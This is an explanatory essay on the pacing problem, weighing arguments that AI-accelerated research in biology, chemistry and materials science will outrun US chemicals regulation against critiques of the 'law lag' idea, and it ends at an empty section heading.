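# The Pacing Problem and AI-Accelerated Biotechnology, Chemistry and Materials Science

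## What the pacing problem is and how regulators keep time

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. Writers on law and policy have raised it about railways, the internet, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. It now comes up in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers use AI to propose new molecules, proteins and crystals and to choose which experiments to run. If that work produces new hazards faster than agencies can examine them, people will be exposed to the hazards before anyone has assessed them. Whether this happens depends partly on who has to start a review, how long the review may take, and what happens to the product in the meantime.

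In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article written for actuaries, Margan treats it as normal for rules to lag behind inventions and keeps the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". Applying that definition requires judging how much lag is reasonable, and the people who developed the idea did not agree on this.

### From Collingridge to the Pacing Project

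The best-known forerunner of the pacing problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). It is costly because of what has grown up around the technology by then, such as factories, suppliers, habits and firms with an interest in carrying on.

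Collingridge's dilemma is close to the pacing problem but not the same. An agency that could write a rule overnight would still face the dilemma, because early in a technology's development it would not know what to write. Collingridge therefore advised keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, and reducing the dogmatism of experts, remedies that had little to do with speed. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge plants. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

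Since 1980, regulators have done better than the starkest version of the dilemma would suggest. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, divides what regulators need into knowledge (what the risk is and what drives it) and control (the legal authority, administrative capacity and political support to act), and finds many cases in which they had enough of both. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A novel factory process, for example, may emit pollutants that toxicologists understand even if nobody fully understands the process. Regulators were also able to start cleaning up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. In civil aviation, the causes of a crash are hard to work out in advance, but a fairly small number of competent operators can build safety into equipment, procedures and training. Parson considers cases harder when the mechanism of harm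 is itself new, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Biology and chemistry probably include both easier and harder cases, since a new solvent may resemble many existing ones but an engineered organism may behave in ways no assessor has seen.

The slogan for the pacing problem comes from Larry Downes, a business consultant and journalist with legal training. According to Selby's (2010) review of Downes's 2009 book, *The Laws of Disruption*, Downes first published it in 1998 as the law of disruption: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially". By 2009 he had changed "political" to "legal". Downes built on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of creative destruction and Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions. His book opens with a railway dispute of the late 1800s in which a lawyer told the US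 Supreme Court that law must adapt to the new technology or collapse.

Downes sees the law's slowness as part of its design. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, published a year before the book, he pointed out that judges apply old precedents to new facts and that legislatures deliberate to curb passion and overreaction (Stanford CIS, 2008). This works well while society changes gradually, but he saw "really no solution" for times when it does not. Selby describes him as a believer in free markets who distrusts regulation, and the same observation about slowness can support letting the law lag as easily as speeding it up.

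The law of disruption also has no unit of measurement. Exponential growth means growth by a constant proportion in each period, and it has described some counts well, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Downes's slogan includes no comparable count of the things a regulator has to deal with. A database of predicted molecules could double in a year when the number of new chemicals on sale hardly changed.

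Three Arizona State University professors, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), edited the book-length treatment of the problem, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. It grew out of the Pacing Project, which the university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics started and the National Science Foundation later funded (ASU News, *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight*). In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant goes further than Downes and argues that the law is, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he writes, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight altogether.

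In the introduction to the volume, Andrew Askland considers a compromise in which the law would leave most research alone, apart from special concerns such as human subjects and dangerous materials, and the appropriate agency would examine a product once somebody offers it to the public. Askland thinks this is too late. Officials who start learning at the last minute will cause delay and uncertainty, and by then the technology may be "locked in", meaning so tied to other systems that it is hard to change. US chemicals law nevertheless rests largely on this compromise.

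### Discoveries, products and hazards

A discovery is new knowledge, such as a crystal structure that a program predicts or a molecule that a chemist makes once in a flask. A product is something a firm makes for sale or use. A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, and a risk is the chance and size of that harm at a given exposure. Most discoveries never become products or hazards that anyone encounters; for example, nobody is exposed to a toxic molecule that exists only as a database entry.

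The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, which Congress passed in 1976 and amended heavily in 2016. According to EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals*, the agency keeps an inventory of chemicals in US commerce and treats any substance missing from it as new. A company must notify EPA before it makes or imports a new chemical for a commercial purpose, unless an exemption applies. EPA exempts substances made only in small quantities for research and development, on certain conditions. A laboratory could therefore make a thousand new molecules in a year without notifying the agency, because the duty to file generally begins when a company wants to manufacture one of them commercially.

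Hazards do not always come from new products, either. Toxicologists may discover that a solvent people have used for decades causes cancer. Research can also create a hazard when no product is planned, for example when a laboratory makes a virus more dangerous. The number of discoveries is thus a poor guide to both the number of products awaiting review and the number of hazards.

### Premarket review

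In premarket review, an agency examines a product before anyone may sell or use it. Medicines and pesticides go through reviews of this kind, each with its own deadlines and standards of evidence. For industrial chemicals, section 5 of TSCA requires a company to file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it plans to start manufacturing. The company must submit the health and environmental information it holds and describe whatever else it can reasonably find out. It doesn't have to run new tests unless a separate rule, order or agreement requires them, so EPA often has to judge a substance for which little data exists.

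EPA's *PMN Review Process* charts the stages of the assessment. Staff check the chemistry and search for existing information. A "structure activity team" estimates the molecule's likely toxicity from its resemblance to others. Assessors estimate how much of it will be released and who will be exposed. The agency combines these findings in a "focus" stage and then makes its decision.

Five findings are open to it, and they lead to different outcomes:

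- If the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start at once, even if part of the 90 days remains.
- If the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, EPA must limit or ban it.
- If the information is too thin for a reasoned judgment, if the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or if production and exposure will be substantial, EPA must issue an order limiting the chemical as far as necessary. The company may then manufacture only within the terms of the order.

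EPA may not consider costs when it judges the risk. Within 90 days of issuing a restrictive order, it must also consider whether to write a rule on uses of the chemical that depart from the order, and either begin that rule or publish its reasons for not doing so.

For good cause, EPA may extend a review by up to 90 days in total. If it still has not decided, it must normally refund the company's fee. It remains obliged to decide, and the company may not manufacture the chemical in the meantime. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA's reviews overran the 90 days in 2026, as in previous years. Delay directly harms the company. It protects the public from exposure to an unexamined chemical, but may keep people using an older, worse one that the new chemical would have replaced.

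### Rulemaking

Rulemaking is the legal procedure by which an agency writes, consults on and issues a binding regulation. The agency must act first, usually with no applicant waiting for an answer. Margan describes the standard form, called notice and comment. Officials spend months or years drafting a proposed rule. The agency publishes it for public comment, reviews the comments, changes the text and issues the final rule. For minor and uncontroversial matters, the agency can instead publish a "direct final" rule, which takes effect if nobody objects within a set number of days. For contested matters, it can try to negotiate a draft with industry and public advocates beforehand, but notice and comment still follows.

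Part of the delay is deliberate. Margan notes that an early rule can stifle a technology that is still taking shape, and that many technologies fail early, so work on a rule may be wasted. Evidence of harm also tends to emerge only after many people have used a technology. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, which officials face in their routine work.

A court can overturn a rule even after it is final. In 2024 EPA issued a rule restricting methylene chloride, a solvent long used in paint strippers, and industry groups sued. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court struck the rule down on September 15, 2026, finding errors of law and too little evidence for EPA's decision. Other challengers want stricter rules. The Yurok Tribe challenged EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, and in May 2026 another appeals court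 sent it back to the agency. According to National Law Review, the judges held that EPA had not justified leaving several routes of exposure unregulated, including wastewater and recyclable goods.

An agency may be late with a rule or never start one. Many possible rules have no deadline. Even when Congress has set one, missing it does not normally create a rule, and the product stays on the market under existing rules. Someone outside the agency then has to press it to act. TSCA, in the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2023), provides for citizens' lawsuits and petitions. EPA can be late in answering petitions too, and by June 2026 it was overdue on one about chemicals in laundry detergents.

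### Assessment of substances already in use

Chemicals already in commerce when TSCA became law counted as existing substances and did not have to pass premarket review. EPA examines them through a separate process, risk evaluation, which again the agency ordinarily has to start. It selects a substance, sets the scope and publishes a draft evaluation. EPA's regulation, which J. J. Keller reproduces in *Risk evaluation timeframes and actions*, gives the public at least 60 days to comment on the draft. The agency must finish within three years of starting, or three and a half with an extension.

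After EPA finds that a substance poses an unreasonable risk, it must still issue a rule to restrict the substance, under the U.S. Code section titled *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures*. Drafting the rule, taking comments, issuing the final text and defending it against any lawsuit all add time to the three years.

Under current law, opponents cannot challenge a finding of unreasonable risk until the rule is final (Mondaq, *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA*, 2026). A court may therefore reject the finding only after EPA has based a regulation on it. This happened with methylene chloride, where the judges threw out the risk finding along with the rule. The House draft would have allowed lawsuits as soon as an evaluation was final. But Congress postponed its amendments to TSCA and extended only EPA's power to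 charge fees, until December 11, 2026 (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

If EPA misses the deadline for an evaluation, people go on making and using the substance. The remedy is again a lawsuit, and in June 2026 EPA was under a court order to complete ten evaluations by the end of the year. A slow premarket review, by contrast, keeps a new chemical off the market, whether or not it is dangerous. It therefore makes little sense to add the two delays together to measure how unprotected the public is.

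### Three meanings of "the gap"

People who say the gap between technology and regulation is growing may mean any of three quantities. Delay is the time from the start of a case to a decision. Open cases are those not yet decided, and the backlog is the portion still undecided after the legal deadline. Coverage concerns hazards that no rule reaches, so no case ever opens. Some hazards are left out by oversight or because lawmakers wrote the rules for an older technology. Others are left out deliberately, as with TSCA's exemption for research quantities.

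The first two are linked by simple arithmetic. If an office decides as many cases as it receives, then

open cases = decisions per year × average delay in years.

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It means that a busy office with many open cases can still finish each one faster than a quiet office with few.

In a hypothetical country, a Paint Office must approve every new paint except those that firms make in small batches. Some of the exempt paints are hazardous. Each row of the table shows the office after a change, once conditions have settled.

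| Situation | Decisions per year | Average delay | Open cases | Hazardous paints outside the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 6 months | 50 | 10 |
| Filings double and the office buys better software | 200 | 4 months | 67 | 10 |
| Firms switch to small batches and the office loses staff | 40 | 12 months | 40 | 30 |
| Parliament ends the exemption | 160 | 9 months | 120 | 0 |

Better software cuts the delay by a third, but open cases still rise because twice as many paints go through review. When firms switch to small batches, open cases fall below their starting level, while the delay doubles and three times as many hazardous paints go unreviewed. Ending the exemption triples the number of open cases, but it is the only change that gets every hazardous paint reviewed. Someone who looked only at open cases would rank the third situation best of the four and the last one worst.

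## The view that AI widens the gap

When Marchant argued in 2011 that technology was speeding up while the law slowed down, he had nanotechnology, genetics and the internet in mind. People who now worry about AI keep most of his account of the law but expect technology to accelerate far more than he did. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will make research much faster. The support for this comes from trends in the cost and quality of AI systems, combined with an economic model of how research effort produces technology.
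2. Enough of the speed-up will reach biology, chemistry and materials science for new hazards to appear faster there. This is a forecast that simulations, better-chosen experiments and robots will make up for slow laboratory work.
3. Legislatures, agencies and courts will not speed up as much. Here the evidence is their past record, along with the limits on how fast people can read, deliberate and agree.
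4. Some of the new hazards could do harm that nobody can undo, so regulators can't wait for accidents to teach them. This depends on what the hazards are, and engineered pathogens are the main example.

If all four are true, people will face more hazards that nobody has assessed, and one of those hazards could be catastrophic.

### Marchant's evidence

Marchant supported the claim of acceleration mainly with counts. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, held 606 sequences in 1982 and more than 108 million in 2009. The cost of sequencing DNA had fallen about 100,000-fold in ten years. These figures measure research rather than products awaiting review. Patent applications, a somewhat closer measure of products, grew worldwide by an average of 4.7% a year from 1995 to 2005, a rate at which they would double in about fifteen years.

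Marchant's case that the law is slow is stronger. Congress can take up only a few issues in a session, often acts only after a crisis, and may then leave a statute alone for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis to justify a rule and defend it in court, and legal scholars call the resulting slowdown ossification. Court cases can outlast the technology they concern. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals judges remarked that they were ruling on conduct from six years earlier. Most of this shows that the law is slow, not that it is getting slower. As evidence that it is getting slower, Marchant pointed to a few agencies that had cut back on making rules, and he acknowledged that scholars disagreed about the extent and causes of ossification.

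An outdated rule can be too strict rather than too weak, as the Delaney Clause was for decades. Congress passed the clause in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later came to think that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

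*Governing the AI-biotech Convergence* (2026), an article in *EMBO Reports*, makes Marchant's complaint about today's biotechnology, citing gene editing, which quickly challenged international rules on genetically modified organisms. Legal categories cause part of this trouble. Even a very fast agency would have to decide whether a gene-edited plant counts as genetically modified under a definition that lawmakers wrote before gene editing existed.

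Marchant now concludes, in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (2020), that there is no single best solution to the pacing problem, only a mix of second-best ones. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he favours standards and guidelines that governments cannot directly enforce.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published with Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues for a much steeper acceleration. It starts from two trends. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean that developers could run about 25 times as many equally capable models each year as the year before, while human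 research effort grows by about 4% a year.

From this they conclude that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as human effort. The figure compares growth rates, not amounts of research. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. The comparison slightly overstates AI's lead because it counts every improvement in hardware and software toward AI's growth but leaves out much of what better tools do for human researchers. Correcting for that would hardly close a gap of several hundredfold.

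AI's contribution to research starts from a low base, so even fast growth makes little difference until it about equals that of all human researchers together, a point the authors call parity. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades and may do so within one. The decade of rapid progress they describe would start soon after parity, perhaps a few years later.

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow a formula from the economics of growth:

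growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 68%. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. When effort grows steadily at 4% a year, technology grows at 0.75 ÷ 2.4 × 4%, or 1.25% a year. A "century" of progress means a hundred years at that rate.

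Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires technology to grow ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, to keep up as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that is an increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4^10). In the paper's conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year after parity, or nearly ten-million-fold over the decade. By the formula, this would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

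The formula counts only thinking as an input to research, so the authors also try a version in which thinking counts for 70%, roughly labour's share of US research spending, and physical work and equipment count for 30%. If laboratories don't grow at all, the required increase in thinking is then about 7,400-fold. The authors allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below their forecast. But this version assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories.

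In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic assumption, which they credit to Phil Trammell: AI researchers quickly finish the work that can be done in parallel, and further progress has to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about thirteenfold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this assumption "the case no longer seems clear", especially once they account for ideas getting harder to find. The whole forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of research consists of waiting, which matters more in biology than in mathematics.

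### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people think and learn at their usual pace and institutions keep to their old schedules. They call this asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up by the same factor, the same events would instead happen in the same order at earlier dates.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a version of the years from 1925 to 2025 with all the same technological change, but with everyone awake for only 100 minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have ten years' worth of waking time to understand a century of inventions and decide what to do about them, just as they would if they kept normal hours and the inventions arrived in ten years. The paper also speeds up the Cuban missile crisis tenfold, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how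 to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having only 24 hours to decide would have led to a much riskier course.

The same arithmetic applies to regulators. At ten times the present rate of change, EPA's 90-day review of a new chemical would span as much technological change as about two and a half years do now. A three-year risk evaluation would span thirty years' worth. The substance would stay the same, so its toxicity data would still hold, but the evaluators' account of who uses it, in what quantities, and what could replace it might be badly out of date.

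*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the effect on the pacing problem at "tenfold". This figure is not a measurement. It follows from assuming that technology speeds up tenfold and government does not speed up at all. The paper's analogy with the fixed number of hours in a person's day also overlooks an agency's ability to hire, which matters for routine work. Ten times as many reviewers could handle ten times as many filings, each within the same 90 days. Hiring helps less when a single committee has to make a decision or governments have to negotiate.

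Their example of a rigid schedule comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. FDA has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days in advance, and the authors suggest that this requirement may have caused the wait, though it could account for only about half of the delay.

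### Harm that nobody can undo

Much regulation depends on learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the rules for other planes. Marchant observed that Congress often acts only after a disaster. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error shaped human attitudes to dangers such as epidemics, droughts and wars. People could learn this way because even the worst of those disasters did not determine the long-term fate of the species. Trial and error fails if society can't recover from the first accident.

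Chemical and biological hazards differ widely in how much a late ban can achieve. Banning a solvent ends most new exposure once people stop using it, though the ban comes too late for people who are already ill. Banning a persistent pollutant stops production but leaves whatever has reached the soil and water. An organism that spreads from person to person multiplies on its own, and no agency can recall it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes engineered pathogens among its main concerns, on the grounds that faster technological progress would make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

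A made-up example shows why speed matters. Suppose that five new hazards of this kind appear each year and that governments take two years to bring each one under control, so ten are uncontrolled at any time. If each of the ten has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is about 1%. If hazards appear ten times as fast and governments still take two years, a hundred are uncontrolled at any time, and the chance over a decade rises to about 9.5%. Governments can't use early accidents to shorten the two-year delay, as they could with ordinary hazards, because the first accident is the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

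This part of the argument doesn't strictly depend on AI or acceleration. A single sufficiently dangerous pathogen would be enough at any pace of research. Acceleration creates more chances for something to go wrong and leaves less time to prepare.

Faster research can also bring protection sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems for spotting new pathogens. Slowing all research would delay these defences too, and would leave people exposed to existing diseases for longer. The danger of irreversible harm is therefore a better reason to develop defences first and restrict a few kinds of work than to slow biology or chemistry in general.

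### From faster thinking to physical products

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. They add that the world could have a century of progress in a decade even with no progress in medicine, provided that other fields advanced enough. Their forecast could therefore come true while the number of new drugs reaching regulators hardly changed, which weakens the link between the forecast and medicines, solvents and materials.

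They do give reasons to think that laboratory sciences would benefit. Simulations could replace some physical experiments in synthetic biology, biochemistry and materials science. If experiments became the bottleneck, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful ones. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and robots.

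*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) calculates how such gains would affect a single project. The hypothetical project takes 36 months, about the length of a PhD: 24 months of thinking and writing, nine months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and three months of waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, that nobody can speed up. The paper divides the first two durations by a speed-up factor and leaves the third unchanged.

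| Speed-up of thinking and writing | Speed-up of laboratory work | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 19.5 months |
| 100 times | None | 12.2 months |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.6 months |

The doubling in the second row is their estimate of what the AI of 2025 could deliver as its use spreads. The tenfold speed-up in the last row matches the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind, but it needs very capable laboratory robots as well as very capable AI. Even with infinitely fast thinking and robots, the project would take three months, so no technology could make it more than twelve times as fast without changing the experiment. The maximum speed-up is much lower for studies that follow animals or patients for months.

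The team also showed its figures to eight senior biomedical researchers, seven of whom thought a 25-fold speed-up in carrying out experiments was too optimistic. The sample is small, and because the researchers answered in 2025, their doubts about how well AI can design experiments may already be out of date. Their remarks about waiting, such as one researcher's point that drawing blood from 200 people takes time, are less likely to become outdated.

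These projects end with a published paper. A company that wants to sell a drug must still run human trials and set up manufacturing, and AI can only partly reduce the delay from each step. An attacker, or a laboratory that makes a pathogen more dangerous, does not need to prove that the result is safe and effective. The steps that delay new medicines may therefore do little to delay the hazards that worry people most.

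### Whether institutions would stay slow

If AI can speed up research, it can presumably speed up government too. For example, it could summarise evidence for a reviewer, draft a rule, or sort thousands of public comments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but argue that the speed of human brains and the calendars of institutions would still limit good decisions.

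They give several reasons for expecting this limit to last. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and very capable AI might not shorten the talks much. Political leaders may distrust the advice or follow only the parts they like. In March 2025, when they were writing, US and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public AI models. AI may also help people create some hazards before it is good enough to help officials control them.

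Some of these obstacles would be fairly easy to remove. Governments can change their rules on buying software, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* urges them to do so. Congress can shorten a notice period, but not the time cells take to divide. The time people need to understand a question and reach agreement is harder to reduce, but it may be a small part of the total. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite research in which peer review at journals took 17 weeks, though reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Most of that delay was waiting, which better organisation could reduce.

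The same team found that ethics approval for research takes between 50 and 138 days on average. Of the seven researchers who gave an opinion, four thought AI could plausibly make approval a hundred times faster. As a group, the researchers were more hopeful about approvals than about laboratory work, which is the opposite of what asymmetric acceleration predicts. But an ethics committee has an easier job than an agency that must write a contested rule and defend it in court, so the researchers' optimism may not apply to EPA.

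Governments can also act quickly when they are spending money. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab may produce knowledge that regulators need, but others will have to turn that knowledge into rules.

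The gap widens even if institutions speed up, as long as hazards speed up more. Suppose that hazards reach an agency ten times as fast and that the agency decides each case in a third of the time. By Little's law, the number of open cases would still settle at more than three times its present level. If hazards arrived only twice as fast, the same improvement would cut the number of open cases by a third.

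## The view that speed is not the main problem

Marchant, MacAskill and Moorhouse all describe regulators as falling behind technology. Two groups of critics doubt this. Some scholars of law and technology think "lag" poorly describes the problems that arise when people apply old rules to new things. Some researchers who study AI's effects on society expect people and organisations to take a long time to put AI to use, however capable it becomes. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other, because the first would apply equally to railways and the second is a forecast about AI.

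### Four problems behind the word "lag"

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, doubts that it makes sense to picture law and technology on a single track, with law a measurable distance behind. She asks what lawyers are complaining about when they use this picture, and finds that legal problems usually start when an invention lets people do something they could not do before. An electric can opener saves time but calls for no new law. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) let infertile couples have children genetically related to them, but it also produced embryos outside the body, which courts had never dealt with.

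New conduct such as IVF can lead to calls for special rules. Some people wanted governments to restrict IVF because they thought it unnatural or worried about the health of mothers and children. Others wanted more of it, and some governments required health insurers to cover it. A country may lack an IVF statute because its legislators were slow or because they chose to leave the matter to doctors and patients, and the absence of a statute does not show which.

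A second problem is uncertainty about how existing rules apply. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple in Tennessee disputed what should happen to their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeals court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and decided by weighing the parties' interests. IVF also made the word "mother" ambiguous, since one woman can supply the egg and another give birth. A legislator writing a custody law fifty years earlier could not have prevented this ambiguity by drafting more carefully. Most inventions cause no such confusion, a point Bennett Moses illustrates with an old joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law on churns.

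Sometimes a rule is clear but covers too little or too much. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers who had an impairment. Genetic tests then let employers turn away healthy people who were likely to fall ill later. The federal agency that enforces the Act said in 1995 that the Act covered such people, but the Supreme Court later read it as covering only present disabilities. Congress dealt with genetic discrimination in a separate law in 2008. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, covered too much because it banned food additives even when their risks were trivial.

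The last of her four problems is obsolescence, where the facts that justified a rule no longer hold. In 1872 California made a husband the legal father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. This was reasonable when nobody had a better way to establish paternity. Courts began to accept blood tests as evidence in the 1930s, and DNA tests later made the answer nearly certain. A rule can also become obsolete because it is too hard to enforce. Some people have argued that this happens to bans on drugs in sport once chemists can make drugs that no test detects.

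These problems need different remedies. A court can settle an uncertainty once somebody brings a dispute. A law that covers too little usually needs a legislature to extend it, and an obsolete one needs somebody to repeal it. Hiring more toxicologists at EPA would not help with any of the cases above.

Lawmakers often hope to avoid all four problems by writing "technology-neutral" rules. Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show why this is difficult. A law that requires one type of brake is unfair to makers of a better type, so a legislator might instead require every car to stop within a set distance. That rule works for all existing brakes, but fails if somebody invents a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The legislator can keep making the wording more general, but ends up with something like "everyone must act so as to preserve human life", which is too vague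 to guide a car maker. She concludes that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules, because no drafter can foresee every invention.

Her account implies that the number of new molecules is a poor measure of legal trouble in chemistry. A thousand new solvents might raise none of her four problems, because TSCA plainly applies to all of them, whereas a single gene-edited organism could raise several. But EPA would still have to review every solvent a company wanted to manufacture, and her four problems don't include that workload. They explain gaps in coverage much better than they explain delays or a growing backlog.

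### The same invention under different laws

Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, disputes "technological exceptionalism", the idea that some technologies are so new that they require systematic changes to the law. She reasons that if an invention's features forced lawmakers to respond in a particular way, countries that adopted it should have ended up with similar laws. She looks for such similarity in the histories of the printing press, the camera, the computer, the internet and the drone, and does not find it.

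Jones's clearest case is computers. The German state of Hesse passed a law on automated data processing at the start of the 1970s. Sweden followed in 1973, West Germany as a whole in 1977 and France in 1978. The United States had the same machines and held its own hearings, but Congress limited its privacy act to federal agencies and passed separate rules for particular fields such as credit reporting. Jones attributes the difference to politics and history. Europeans remembered what governments had done with personal records earlier in the century, while many American officials saw computers as a cure for waste and bias.

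Lawyers responded to the camera before it had spread widely. In 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published an article proposing a right to privacy, and later writers have often described the article as a reaction to cheap photography. A Kodak then cost $25. The one-dollar Brownie, which made cameras available to children, came out in 1900. A French court had gone further in 1867, when it let the novelist Alexandre Dumas stop the sale of embarrassing photographs even though he had sold the rights to them.

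Her biological example is the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to be prone to cancer. The US patent office granted a patent on it. Canada refused one, and its Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2002, although the two countries' patent laws use almost the same words. The Canadian judges knew what the mouse was but disagreed with the Americans about whether such an animal can be patented, so they were not behind in any useful sense.

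Jones's cases are good evidence that a technology does not determine the content of the law. This result is weaker than it may seem, because someone can complain that regulators are too slow without believing that all countries must adopt the same rule. All five of her main cases also concern information, where a late law can still do a lot of good. She accepts that it is still reasonable to study a new technology first and then ask which laws should change.

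Drones do not fit clearly on either side. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned commercial drones until it had written rules for them, which annoyed American manufacturers. British officials added drones to their existing code on surveillance cameras. The American agency was slower, but its delay held drones back rather than leaving them unregulated, much as an unfinished premarket review holds back a new chemical.

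### Law at the beginning of a technology

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, objects to the idea that technology comes first and law second. Scholars in her field call the alternative "co-production", meaning that people make laws and technologies together and each affects the other. The University of Oxford wrote in its announcement of the 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures that the usual picture of law as a follower "profoundly misrepresents" the relationship.

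In 1975, for example, soon after biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a group of them met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut examine the meeting in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The biologists worried mainly that a dangerous microbe might escape from a laboratory, so they recommended four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. They excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda. They also left out the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because they did not think they could assess its risks reliably.

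The Reagan administration later decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and to leave the process largely alone. Research therefore had almost no oversight apart from containment rules. American officials approved engineered crops with little public debate, and activists had to sue to make the officials carry out environmental reviews that the law already required. Many of the questions left out at Asilomar came up again in boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization.

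The Asilomar scientists met early, years before Genentech, an early biotechnology company, produced human insulin in engineered bacteria. The problem was who attended and what they agreed to discuss. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Holding the same meeting earlier would not have answered his objection.

US chemicals law is a plainer example. When an EPA assessor struggles to reach a decision within 90 days, it is partly because Congress chose not to make companies routinely test new chemicals before the EPA reviews them, though it may look as if the assessor has simply fallen behind the chemists.

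Jasanoff also objects on political grounds. According to *The Law-Lag Narrative*, an online reference entry from the You On AI Field Guide, she argues in her book *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) that the story that lag is unavoidable undermines the legitimacy of governing technology. If officials believe that rules must always arrive too late, they have an excuse for not writing them. *The Social Costs of Innovation*, a conference text on patents and related rights, finds a similar habit among lawyers, who describe any clash between law and invention as a temporary lag and so avoid asking whether the invention is desirable.

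Times Higher Education's review of *The Ethics of Invention* reports Sheila Jasanoff's view that legal protections usually lag behind new technology. Her most detailed case is the 1984 release of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Protections may usually come late because governments repeatedly choose not to act, in which case the delay is common but not inevitable.

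### Whether law acts in time

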